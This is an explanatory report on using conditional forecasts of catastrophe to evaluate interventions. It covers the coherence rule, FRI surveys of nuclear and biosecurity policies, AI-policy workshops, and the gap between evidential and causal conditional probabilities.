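# Conditional forecasts of catastrophe as a way to evaluate interventions

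## What is a conditional forecast of catastrophe, and what could it tell a decision-maker?

A conditional forecast is the probability someone assigns to an outcome, assuming that a stated event happens. Since the early 2020s, a small group of researchers, many of them at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), has collected conditional forecasts of catastrophes such as a nuclear war that kills ten million people, an engineered epidemic, or human extinction caused by artificial intelligence. The researchers ask how likely the catastrophe is if governments adopt a policy and how likely it is if they don't, and treat the difference as an estimate of the policy's effect on the risk.

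Conditional forecasts rely on people's opinions because the ordinary ways of evaluating a policy don't work for catastrophes. A health ministry can vaccinate some towns before others and compare how many people get sick in each. But if a policy prevents human extinction, nobody can tell whether extinction would have happened without it, and if the policy fails, nobody is left to learn from the failure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined existential risks as those that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and observed that they leave "no opportunity to learn from errors". Catastrophes short of extinction would leave survivors, but there is hardly any data on them. For example, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

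Officials act on forecasts of these events regardless, mostly without writing them down. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, argues that holding a congressional hearing on AI risk already assumes that the risk is big enough to matter, but hardly anyone there names a starting figure. Vague words can also mislead officials. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at the Bay of Pigs at 30% and passed this on to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean favorable odds.

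### Definitions and a worked example

Let U be the ultimate question, the far-off outcome of interest, and let C be the condition. P(U) is the unconditional forecast, the probability of U without assuming whether C happens. P(U|C), read "the probability of U given C", is the forecast assuming C happens, and P(U|not C) is the forecast assuming it does not.

Relative risk is the forecast given the condition divided by the forecast without that assumption, so 0.75 means a 25% reduction. Absolute risk reduction is the forecast without the policy minus the forecast with it, in percentage points. The same relative reduction can correspond to quite different absolute reductions. If one person puts the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 1%, and both think a policy would cut that risk by a quarter, the first expects it to remove 1.25 percentage points of risk and the second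 0.25.

The three forecasts are not free to take any values. Either C happens or it does not, so the unconditional forecast must be an average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely C is:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

This is the coherence rule, and it implies that P(U) always lies between P(U|C) and P(U|not C). A forecaster who says that a treaty would lower the risk and that its failure would too has made a mistake.

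The figures for an example come from Williams and colleagues, who surveyed 110 specialists in nuclear weapons policy. The median specialist gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. One of the policies in the survey was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median specialist gave it a 15% chance of coming about and a relative risk of 0.75. P(U|C) is therefore 0.75 × 5%, or 3.75%. The rule fixes what remains:

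0.05 = 0.15 × 0.0375 + 0.85 × P(U|not C)

P(U|not C) = (0.05 − 0.005625) / 0.85 ≈ 0.052

The risk without the network is about 5.2%, slightly higher than the unconditional forecast of 5%, because the unconditional forecast already allows for a 15% chance that the network gets built. Building the network lowers the risk by 1.25 percentage points compared with the unconditional forecast, and by nearly 1.5 points compared with not building it. The second comparison is the relevant one for an official deciding whether to build the network, but the relative risks that Williams and colleagues report for policies use the first.

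With an unlikely policy the gap is small enough to ignore. It grows quickly as adoption becomes more likely, even if the unconditional forecast stays at 5% and the relative risk at 0.75:

| Chance of adoption, P(C) | P(U given C) | P(U given not C) | Reduction against no assumption | Reduction against the policy not happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.75% | 5.2% | 1.25 points | 1.5 points |
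| 50% | 3.75% | 6.25% | 1.25 points | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 3.75% | 16.25% | 1.25 points | 12.5 points |

In the last row, a forecaster who says the policy brings a 25% reduction in risk also implies that dropping it would more than triple the risk. Few people who give a near-certain policy a relative risk of 0.75 would notice this implication.

The example's three inputs are medians across a group, and medians do not combine like one person's beliefs. When Williams and colleagues took each specialist's own absolute reduction for the network, the median was 0.85 points, not 1.25. They also told participants to count only the effects of the policy itself and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the state of the world. Ordinary conditional probabilities include that information, so answers given under this instruction need not obey the coherence rule exactly.

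A direct test would also be hopeless. Even if someone could rerun history with and without the network, they would need roughly 3,100 histories of each kind to detect the difference between 3.75% and 5.2% by the usual standards of a medical trial (5% significance, 80% power).

### Policies, technical advances and outside events

The condition in a conditional forecast can be anything a question-writer can state clearly, and the forecast's use depends on who, if anyone, controls that condition.

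A policy is the most direct case, since someone can choose it. Forecasts of the same catastrophe under several policies let a decision-maker rank them, and a funder can also ask how much a grant would raise the chance of adoption. Williams and colleagues asked how likely each policy was to be adopted, and how likely it would be if a nonprofit team had $500 million to spend on getting it implemented. For the communications network, the median specialist's estimate rose from 15% to 25%. The value of the grant is the extra chance of adoption multiplied by the reduction in risk from adoption, which in the example is about ten percentage points times 1.5 points, or 0.15 points of risk.

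Technical advances are harder to choose or refuse, and forecasts about them serve mainly to set alarm thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a study of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if large language models came to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Because the risk estimate is five times higher under that condition, a government or company can watch for that test result and decide in advance what it will do when a model reaches it. The economist Jason Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026) proposes using the forecast itself as the alarm. Automated forecasters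 with read-only access to AI laboratories' code and research notes would estimate the probability of, say, a biological disaster if a model were deployed, and the estimate would trigger regulation.

The same biosecurity study combined a policy with a technical advance, and the result depends heavily on the baseline. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. The safeguards were protection against users who trick models into giving forbidden answers, and a legal duty on sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A minister could accurately be told that 0.4% is about two-thirds lower than the risk without the safeguards, or that it is a third higher than the original 0.3%.

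Two conditions also do not always cover every possibility. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran in May and June 2026, respondents considered two scenarios for AI progress to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance in the slow scenario, and 10% in the rapid one, that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Many possible futures fall between these two scenarios, so a two-term coherence rule cannot recover P(U) from the two forecasts. The sum would need a term for every scenario.

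Events outside the control of the person asking, such as a war between other countries, are mostly useful for locating disagreement. Two people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe may disagree about how likely the event is, about how much it would matter, or about neither. Williams and colleagues asked specialists and 41 superforecasters, generalists who had been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, about the same events. The groups nearly agreed about the consequences of a war between Russia and the United States. The median specialist thought it would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 3.1, and the median superforecaster by 2.8. They disagreed about both the likelihood and the effect of a conflict between India and Pakistan. The specialists gave it a 20% chance by 2030 and a multiplier of 1.4, while the superforecasters gave it a 6.5% chance and no effect.

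McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, built interviews around questions of this sort, which they call cruxes, and drew each person's answers as a simple diagram of events leading to the catastrophe. Answering such questions can also change a person's own forecast. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes someone who first puts U at 10%. The person then thinks about a related event, estimates its probability and both conditional forecasts, and gets 13% from the coherence rule. Molly argues that if thinking about the event moved the forecast, the event probably matters.

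### From geopolitical tournaments to catastrophes

Domain experts, the other group in most of these studies, take part because they know the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. The nuclear survey required at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. Superforecasters were first identified through a series of tournaments. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had university teams compete to predict geopolitical events such as changes of leadership. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe in *Forecasting Tournaments* how their winning team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the simple average of the crowd, partly by training people to avoid common biases. The project's most accurate forecasters became the first superforecasters. Most of the evidence for their skill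 concerns questions one to six months ahead, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, so neither group has a proven record over the longer periods that matter here.

A tournament needs questions that can be answered definitively by criteria the organizers published beforehand. Writing those criteria is much of the work. McCaslin and colleagues, for instance, counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 people before 2100 as extinction if AI was a proximate cause. A tournament also needs a proper scoring rule, a formula that scores forecasts against the actual outcome so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. The best known is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5%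 chance can expect a score of 0.095 by reporting 5%, and a worse score of 0.100 by reporting either 0% or 10%.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, so it is poorly suited to rare disasters. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 1.96 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 2.00. The logarithmic rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, gives them −4.6 and −6.9, and it gives minus infinity to anyone who called the event impossible. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended the logarithmic rule for this reason.

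Karger and colleagues' paper set out the founding programme for work on conditional forecasts of catastrophe. They began by claiming that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk". Questions that resolve soon may have little to do with extinction, and the questions that plainly matter resolve too late to help anyone, if they resolve at all. Tournaments also rewarded only accuracy, while a policymaker needs to know which questions deserve attention, the reasons for a forecast and what to do next. Karger and colleagues proposed to judge all of these. The possible answers to a good question would lead to clearly different forecasts of the catastrophe, and forecasters who assumed the same answer would largely agree. A good explanation would make the forecasts of people who read it more accurate. Where no outcome could settle a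 question, skilled teams would be rewarded for predicting one another's judgments, a method called reciprocal scoring. In the same year, the researchers who went on to form FRI ran a first large trial of long-range questions, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

For policies, Karger and colleagues wanted forecasters to imagine that a measure took effect immediately, with all else constant. Under the usual wording, "if the government adopts this by 2040", a forecast also reflects the circumstances in which a government would adopt the measure. Their example is a steep carbon tax, which might look useless only because legislatures would not pass it until Florida had flooded. They also preferred absolute to relative reductions in risk, since halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 is worth far more than halving a risk of 1 in 100,000, and they divided the reduction by the cost. The measure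 with the highest ratio is not always the best choice. Of three measures that cut a risk by 1% for $1 million, 2% for $100 million and 5% for $1 billion, the first is the best value per dollar, but a government with $100 million to spend on one of them should take the second.

Karger and colleagues illustrated the possible benefit with an example in which ordinary expert advice lowers a 10% risk of extinction to 8%, and advice improved by their methods lowers it to 5.7%. They made up the multipliers behind the second figure and called them guesswork. They also acknowledged that no outcome can ever settle a claim about what adopting a policy immediately would have done, and that two teams that rank policies the same way may simply share a misconception.

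## What have forecasters said particular interventions would do?

Williams and colleagues carried out much of the programme that Karger and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. Between June and August 2024, 109 nuclear specialists and 39 superforecasters estimated how six general policies, first separately and then all together, would change the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. Participants were to assume that work on each policy began immediately. Without assuming any of these policies, the median superforecaster put the risk at 1% and the median specialist put it at 5%. The median was 10% among 401 members of the US public who answered a shorter version of the survey.

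### Six policies against nuclear catastrophe

The researchers drew their list of policies from interviews with 14 experienced nuclear-policy experts, an earlier survey of the same participants, and proposals by arms-control organizations. They acknowledge that the list leans towards restraint. Few of the policies test the view, held by some specialists, that stronger arsenals deter war.

Each policy came with a written description of the action required and a deadline, and some were far more demanding than others. The crisis communications network had to let leaders talk directly over encrypted lines, with every nuclear-armed state actively taking part. For the "failsafe reviews", every nuclear-armed state had to study how it might launch by accident or in error and produce a report with plans for reducing those risks, but it did not have to carry out the plans. The test-ban treaty had to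 be ratified by all nuclear-armed states. The treaty ending production of uranium and plutonium for weapons only had to be signed by India, Pakistan and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and it did not cover existing stockpiles.

The other two policies concerned how launch decisions are made. Under one, a US president could not order a nuclear strike without the approval of the vice president and the Speaker of the House, who could withhold it only if the order was invalid or unlawful. Under the other, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would agree on a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and declare a moratorium on the uses they judged high-risk.

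The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Assumed deadline | Cut in risk, specialists | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption without and with $500 million, specialists | The same, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | January 2030 | 25% | 15% | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | January 2026 | 20% | 10% | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |
| Moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command | January 2027 | 20% | 7% | 20%, 30% | 9%, 12% |
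| Test-ban treaty ratified | January 2030 | 10% | 5% | 6.5%, 10% | 5%, 7% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | January 2026 | 10% | 3% | 10%, 20% | 4%, 5% |
| Treaty ending production of weapons material | January 2030 | 9% | 3% | 5%, 6.5% | 5%, 9% |
| All six together | as above | 50% | 42% | not forecast | not forecast |

The superforecasters expected a smaller percentage reduction in risk from every policy, and they also started from a lower estimate of the risk. The median superforecaster thought the crisis network would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.85 for the median specialist. About 40% of specialists thought the test-ban treaty would leave the risk unchanged, and about as many thought the same of the treaty on weapons material. Forecasters disagreed most about ending the president's sole authority. Some thought this would raise the risk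 (8% of specialists and 11% of superforecasters), because it might slow the United States down in a crisis or make its threats less credible. Specialists with longer careers in the field tended to expect less from the policies.

Supporters of the crisis network often cited the Cuban Missile Crisis. Doubters replied that some states already leave their hotlines unanswered, and that better communication does nothing about the reasons states go to war. Supporters of the failsafe reviews expected fewer accidental launches and better decisions by leaders in a crisis. The superforecasters' estimate that the reviews would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10% depends on that second benefit. They gave a 0.1% chance that, before 2030, a state would launch a nuclear weapon in the mistaken belief that it was under attack, and they thought such a launch would triple the risk of catastrophe. If the same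 rate held until 2045, mistaken launches would be involved in only about 1% of the risk they foresaw. The same calculation for the specialists gives about 14%, much closer to the 20% cut they expected.

### Why the six reductions do not add up

Adding the specialists' six medians gives a reduction of 94%, which would leave almost no risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median specialist expected all six policies together to cut the risk by 50%. Simple addition is a poor test, though, because each policy can act only on the risk that the others leave behind. If the policies worked independently of one another, their relative risks would multiply:

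0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.91 ≈ 0.35

That is a reduction of 65%, still more than the specialists expected. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.64, a reduction of 36%, but they expected a 42% reduction from the bundle. By this calculation, they thought the policies would reinforce one another.

Multiplying medians from different questions can mislead, however, and another of the study's results suggests that both groups saw the policies as overlapping. Williams and colleagues averaged each participant's relative risks for five of the policies, leaving out the president's sole authority. The median of these averages was 0.75 for specialists and 0.82 for superforecasters. The product of five numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal, so the typical specialist's five relative risks multiply to at most 0.75⁵, or 0.24, and the typical superforecaster's to at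 most 0.82⁵, or 0.37. If the five policies worked independently, they would together cut the risk by at least 76% on the typical specialist's estimates and 63% on the typical superforecaster's. Both groups expected a much smaller cut, even from a bundle that included a sixth policy.

The most likely explanation is that the interventions overlap. The network, the reviews and the AI moratorium all guard against errors and misunderstandings, and once one of them has caught a false alarm, the others can't further reduce the risk from it. A few specialists (3%) thought the whole bundle would raise the risk, since so much change at once could be destabilizing.

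The specialists' six median absolute reductions sum to 2.01 percentage points, close to their median of 2 points for the bundle. This is probably a coincidence, because medians don't have to add up. If three people each expect a one-point reduction from a different policy and nothing from the other two, the median for every policy is zero, but each person expects one point from the bundle.

The specialists estimated that the risk would be about 2.5% even if the world adopted all six policies, which is higher than the superforecasters' estimate of 1% with none of them.

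### Chances of adoption and the effect of money

Neither group thought governments were likely to adopt any of the six policies. The specialists' highest estimate was 20%, for the AI moratorium, and the superforecasters' was 10%, for the crisis network. When asked to suppose that a nonprofit had $500 million to promote a policy, specialists typically raised their estimates by 20% to 50% of the original figure, and superforecasters by 10% to 40%. Changes in group medians can make the effect look larger. The specialists' median for the failsafe reviews doubled, from 15% to 30%, but the typical specialist raised their own estimate by only 50%.

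The adoption forecasts and the risk forecasts use different deadlines. Participants estimated each policy's effect on risk assuming it was complete by the deadline in the table. For the adoption forecasts, Williams and colleagues set the deadline three years later, to give governments time to decide. The 15% for the crisis network is therefore the chance of a working network by January 2033, while the 25% reduction assumes one by January 2030. Multiplying the two figures slightly overstates the benefit, because a later network has fewer years before 2045 in which to help.

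Participants also ranked the policies, along with three more about particular rivalries such as India and Pakistan's, by where they would like the $500 million to go. The crisis network was in the top three for 70% of specialists and 77% of superforecasters, and the failsafe reviews were for just over 60% of each group. The rankings took the chance of success into account, but Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. In a later article on the survey, which the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* outlines, the researchers again name crisis communication as the most promising option. They describe a promise never to use nuclear weapons first and an end to the president's sole authority to order their use as relatively less important, though both get far more public discussion.

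The results for particular rivalries come from small groups. In the median forecasts of ten specialists, a regular high-level nuclear dialogue between China and the United States would cut the risk by 25% and had a 45% chance of adoption, three times the chance specialists gave the crisis network. Another 25 specialists thought a successor to New START, the US–Russian arms control treaty, would cut the risk by 20%. Very few participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas, so mostly outsiders judged whether those governments would join any of these schemes, and whether joining would change how they behave.

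### Finding the step in a crisis that is worth blocking

The survey mostly covered policies that governments would adopt in peacetime. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) instead started from crises that had already turned violent and looked for the point where intervention would help most. In 2024 they ran three one-day workshops for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, on conflicts between the United States and each of North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop had 12 to 14 participants, including nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters, and 36 people took part in total.

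At each workshop the participants considered four fictional crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. A crisis could then cross five thresholds:

1. another 100 deaths
2. an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces, meaning preparations to launch
3. the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region
4. American use of a nuclear weapon
5. a nuclear strike on a US state

Participants estimated the probability of moving from each stage to the next. They could also add jumps that skipped a stage.

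Kwong and colleagues calculated how much the chance of a strike on a US state would fall if a single step became 1% less likely, but nobody forecast the effect of a policy. The probability of any route to a strike is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so making one step 1% less likely makes every route through it 1% less likely and leaves the other routes unchanged. The reduction in total risk is therefore proportional to the share of the risk that passes through that step. If 70% of the risk passes through a step, making that step 1% less likely reduces the total by 0.7%.

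The steps late in a conflict scored highest: from American nuclear use to a strike on a US state, from the adversary's regional use to American use, and from an alert to regional use. Kwong and colleagues concluded that limiting escalation after the first nuclear weapon has gone off is one of two areas that policymakers have neglected. The participants had few ideas for doing this. When told which step mattered most by their own estimates, they often struggled to name a practical way to block it, and they tended to recommend what they would have recommended before the exercise. Yet most did not regard the situation as hopeless, since in about two-thirds of the answers a nuclear war was more likely to stop at the adversary's regional use than at American use, and least likely to end in a strike on a US state.

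The other neglected area is nuclear alerts early in a crisis. The participants' estimates implied that when an adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert, there is a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people have died by then. States have alerted their nuclear forces several times, so analysts know more about alerts than about what follows a nuclear strike, and alerts may be easier to prevent.

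These rankings were fairly consistent across the three workshops, which is surprising given how much the participants disagreed about the size of the risk. In one Chinese scenario, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of a nuclear strike on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Participants who disagree this much can still produce similar rankings because the rankings depend on how each person divides the risk among the possible routes.

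The method also favors the late steps, though. Participants had to give estimates for the steps between neighboring stages but could skip those for jumps, which may have pushed them towards forecasting stage-by-stage escalation. If escalation can only go stage by stage, all of the risk passes through every step. Kwong and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing a strike on a US state as the outcome raises the scores of the steps just before it. The case for preventing early alerts depends less on this choice. The calculation also leaves out how hard it is to make each step less likely. Making an adversary 1% less likely to retaliate after an American nuclear strike may be far harder than making an early alert 1% less likely. Kwong and colleagues doubt that forecasting can give leaders reliable estimates of how each course of action would change the risk of escalation, and think it is more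 useful for showing how uncertain everyone is.

### Safeguards against a human-caused epidemic

In the biosecurity study of July 2025, participants judged safeguards in a hypothetical world more dangerous than their own. They first considered thirteen scenarios in which language models had gained some capability. The median expert's risk estimate for 2028 rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under several of these, including the one about the virology test. Most of the experts knew both the policy debate and the practical difficulties, since 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

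In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts forecast the effect of safeguards on the assumption that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. The AI safeguards required the most advanced models to be proprietary, with closed weights (the numbers that anyone would need to run and alter the model), and to be protected against jailbreaking (tricking a model into forbidden answers). The biology safeguards required major economies to make companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids screen their customers and orders. In the 50% scenario, both sets together lowered the forecast risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the risk that the AI capability had added.

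The key findings mention jailbreaking and screening but leave out closed weights. This matters for policy because a company can improve its protection against jailbreaking on its own, while a rule on closed weights would stop every developer from releasing its most advanced models openly. Someone who read only the key findings could credit a fairly uncontroversial measure with the effect of a much more contested one.

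The benefit also depends on how likely the assumed capability is. In the 50% scenario, the safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points of risk in 2028. An official who gives that scenario an even chance, and thinks the safeguards would achieve nothing otherwise, should expect a benefit of about 0.43 points. Most of the experts expected the study's capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but at least one capability had arrived within months of the survey. By contrast, most forecasters in a later exercise slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a randomized trial of AI as a laboratory aid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

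### Policies on AI itself

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop on AI policy in 2023. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the results. About 20 people took part, including subject-matter experts and professional forecasters, and on average only five or six answered each question. The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030, asked the experts which developments would lead towards each one, and turned the most important developments and possible responses into forecasting questions.

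Most of the questions took one of two forms. Some asked how likely a policy was if a certain development occurred. The median forecast was a 10% chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI, but 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first. "Moderate" meant serious enough to draw a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the Security Council. The others asked how likely a later development was if a policy was adopted. That development was usually one that might lead to disaster, such as recursive self-improvement, defined here as AI agents improving the surrounding software that lets a language model act on its own.

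Two policies came out as the most promising. The first would restrict application programming interfaces (APIs), through which software sends requests to a model, to stop agents from using APIs to improve themselves. Participants put the chance of recursive self-improvement at 90% without this restriction and 67% with it. The second, an export control, would ban anyone in the United States from publishing the weights of language models above a certain power. Participants put the chance at 60% with both policies, compared with 90% with one or neither.

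Most of the credit may belong to the export controls. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance of adoption by 2027, and both policies together a 5% chance. So in five out of every seven futures with API restrictions, the export controls are there too. If the chance of self-improvement is 60% in those five futures and averages 67% across all seven, it must be about 85% in the other two:

(7 × 0.67 − 5 × 0.60) / 2 ≈ 0.85

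API restrictions alone would then lower the chance only from 90% to 85%. The medians come from five or six people, so these figures are imprecise, but they show how the apparent effect of one policy in a conditional forecast can include the effect of another that tends to accompany it. This is one of several reasons to doubt that differences between conditional forecasts measure cause and effect. In the nuclear survey, Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by telling participants to count only the policy's own effects.

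Workshop participants also expected that, as a possible side effect, limits on computing power would raise the chance of more than ten leading AI developers in 2030 from 51% to 68%, since the biggest companies could no longer pull ahead by using more computing power. The people who examined this question still thought that slower progress would outweigh any extra competition. The median forecast was a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2030. Aldred gives no figure for how any policy would change that 2%, or how much it would fall if recursive self-improvement never happened.

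In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about catastrophe itself, but the policy was much vaguer. The survey, conducted in late 2025, used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. The experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030 under two scenarios. Organizations and governments did nothing new about AI risk under "business as usual", and made pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address it under "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

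For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons development, the average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with the mitigations. For a competitive race between developers, it fell from 16.6% to 7%. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short because they feared that a figure such as a share of national income would anchor people's answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different packages of policies. The results show that the experts think sensible action would help, but a government could not use them to choose between two laws.

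The table sets the main comparisons side by side.

| Source | Who answered | Condition | Outcome | Comparison forecast | Forecast given the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 96 specialists | all six nuclear policies | more than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 | 5% | about 2.5% |
| Williams and colleagues | 37 superforecasters | all six nuclear policies | the same | 1% | about 0.6% |
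| Forecasting Research Institute | 46 experts | AI safeguards and screening of orders | human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| Aldred | 5 or 6 people | API restrictions by 2027 | recursive self-improvement | 90% | 67% |
| Saeri and colleagues | experts on each risk | unspecified "pragmatic mitigations" | catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% | 12% |

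The last two columns can't be used to rank the interventions. The epidemic figures cover a single year, and a risk of 0.4% a year would add up to almost 8% over twenty years. That is higher than the specialists' 5% for nuclear catastrophe, but the death toll needed to count as an epidemic catastrophe is a hundred times smaller. The nuclear comparison forecast is also unconditional, while the epidemic one already assumes a dangerous new capability. Saeri and colleagues' figures are higher partly because a large enough financial loss meets their definition, even without any deaths.

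No 2026 study appears to have asked forecasters how likely a catastrophe is given a named AI policy. The closest example is from 2024, when Williams and colleagues included a moratorium on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems among their six policies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends more questions of this type, because a decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 asked for forecasts of AI catastrophe conditional on the speed of AI progress, not on policy. Some respondents expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill 10% of the population, so their forecasts already include a guess about future policy, which the published figures do not separate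 out.

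## Does the gap between two conditional forecasts show what the intervention causes?

A conditional forecast, P(U|C), is the probability a forecaster would assign to a catastrophe U on learning that governments had adopted a policy C. An official deciding whether to adopt the policy needs the probability of catastrophe if someone brought the policy about, which statisticians write as P(U|do C). The two can differ a lot, for the same reason that patients in intensive care die more often than other hospital patients. Doctors send the sickest patients there, so the death rate is higher even though the care lowers each patient's risk. Writers on the subject call P(U|C) evidential, because the policy's adoption counts as evidence about the world, and they call P(U|do C) causal.

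### How a policy that halves the risk can appear to triple it

Suppose the world is either dangerous or calm, and forecasters can't tell which. A policy halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases, but governments rarely adopt it unless something has alarmed them.

| World | Probability | Risk without the policy | Risk with the policy | Chance that governments adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
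| Calm | 80% | 1% | 0.5% | 5% |

The chance that the world is dangerous and governments adopt the policy is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. The chance that it is calm and they adopt it is 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. Governments therefore adopt the policy 16% of the time, and three-quarters of those cases are in the dangerous world:

P(U|adopted) = 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 0.5% ≈ 7.6%

In the other 84% of cases, the world is dangerous only 8 times out of 84, or 9.5% of the time:

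P(U|not adopted) = 0.095 × 20% + 0.905 × 1% ≈ 2.8%

So a policy that halves the risk appears to nearly triple it. The causal forecasts look quite different, because imposing the policy does nothing to make the world dangerous or calm:

P(U|do adopt) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2.4%

P(U|do not adopt) = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%

The forecaster's answers of 7.6% and 2.8% are the right probabilities for someone who reads in a newspaper that governments have, or have not, adopted the policy. They also satisfy the coherence rule (0.16 × 7.6% + 0.84 × 2.8% gives the unconditional forecast of 3.6%), so checking answers for coherence can't detect the problem.

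Much smaller differences in adoption are enough to mislead. If governments adopted the policy 14.5% of the time in the dangerous world, about three times as often as in the calm one, both conditional forecasts would be 4.5% and the policy would look useless. The bias can also make a policy look better than it is. Rival states tend to sign treaties when relations are good. Suppose they sign an ineffective treaty 20% of the time in the calm world and 5% of the time in the dangerous one. The risk is then 2.1% with the treaty and 5.3% without it, so the treaty appears to cut the risk by 60%.

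Even a correct causal forecast can give a wrong estimate of a policy's effect if the forecaster compares it with the unconditional forecast. The policy halves the risk, from 4.8% to 2.4%, but 2.4% is only a third below the unconditional 3.6%. As with the communications network earlier, the unconditional forecast already allows for adoption. Here, most of the futures with adoption are dangerous, and the policy removes the most risk in those futures, so the error is larger than the 16% chance of adoption would suggest.

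### Real forecasts with the same problem

*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, published by FutureSearch, a company that sells automated forecasts, reports asking the language model Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. The model answered 62% if US legislators paused the training of the most advanced AI models before the end of 2026, and 8% if they didn't. Its written reasoning contained no argument that a pause would cause damage. It put the chance of a pause at 1.5%, because it thought only a severe shock could push a Republican Congress and an administration opposed to such rules into passing one within weeks. The same shock would make heavy damage likely. A minister who saw only the two percentages could conclude that a pause makes an AI disaster about eight times as likely.

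Human traders have produced similar figures. Dynomight's blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) discusses a play-money market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022. The prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks this is probably because NATO and Russian aircraft would clash and the conflict would escalate. But the prices would look the same if a no-fly zone had no effect on the risk and only revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive enough to send tanks as well.

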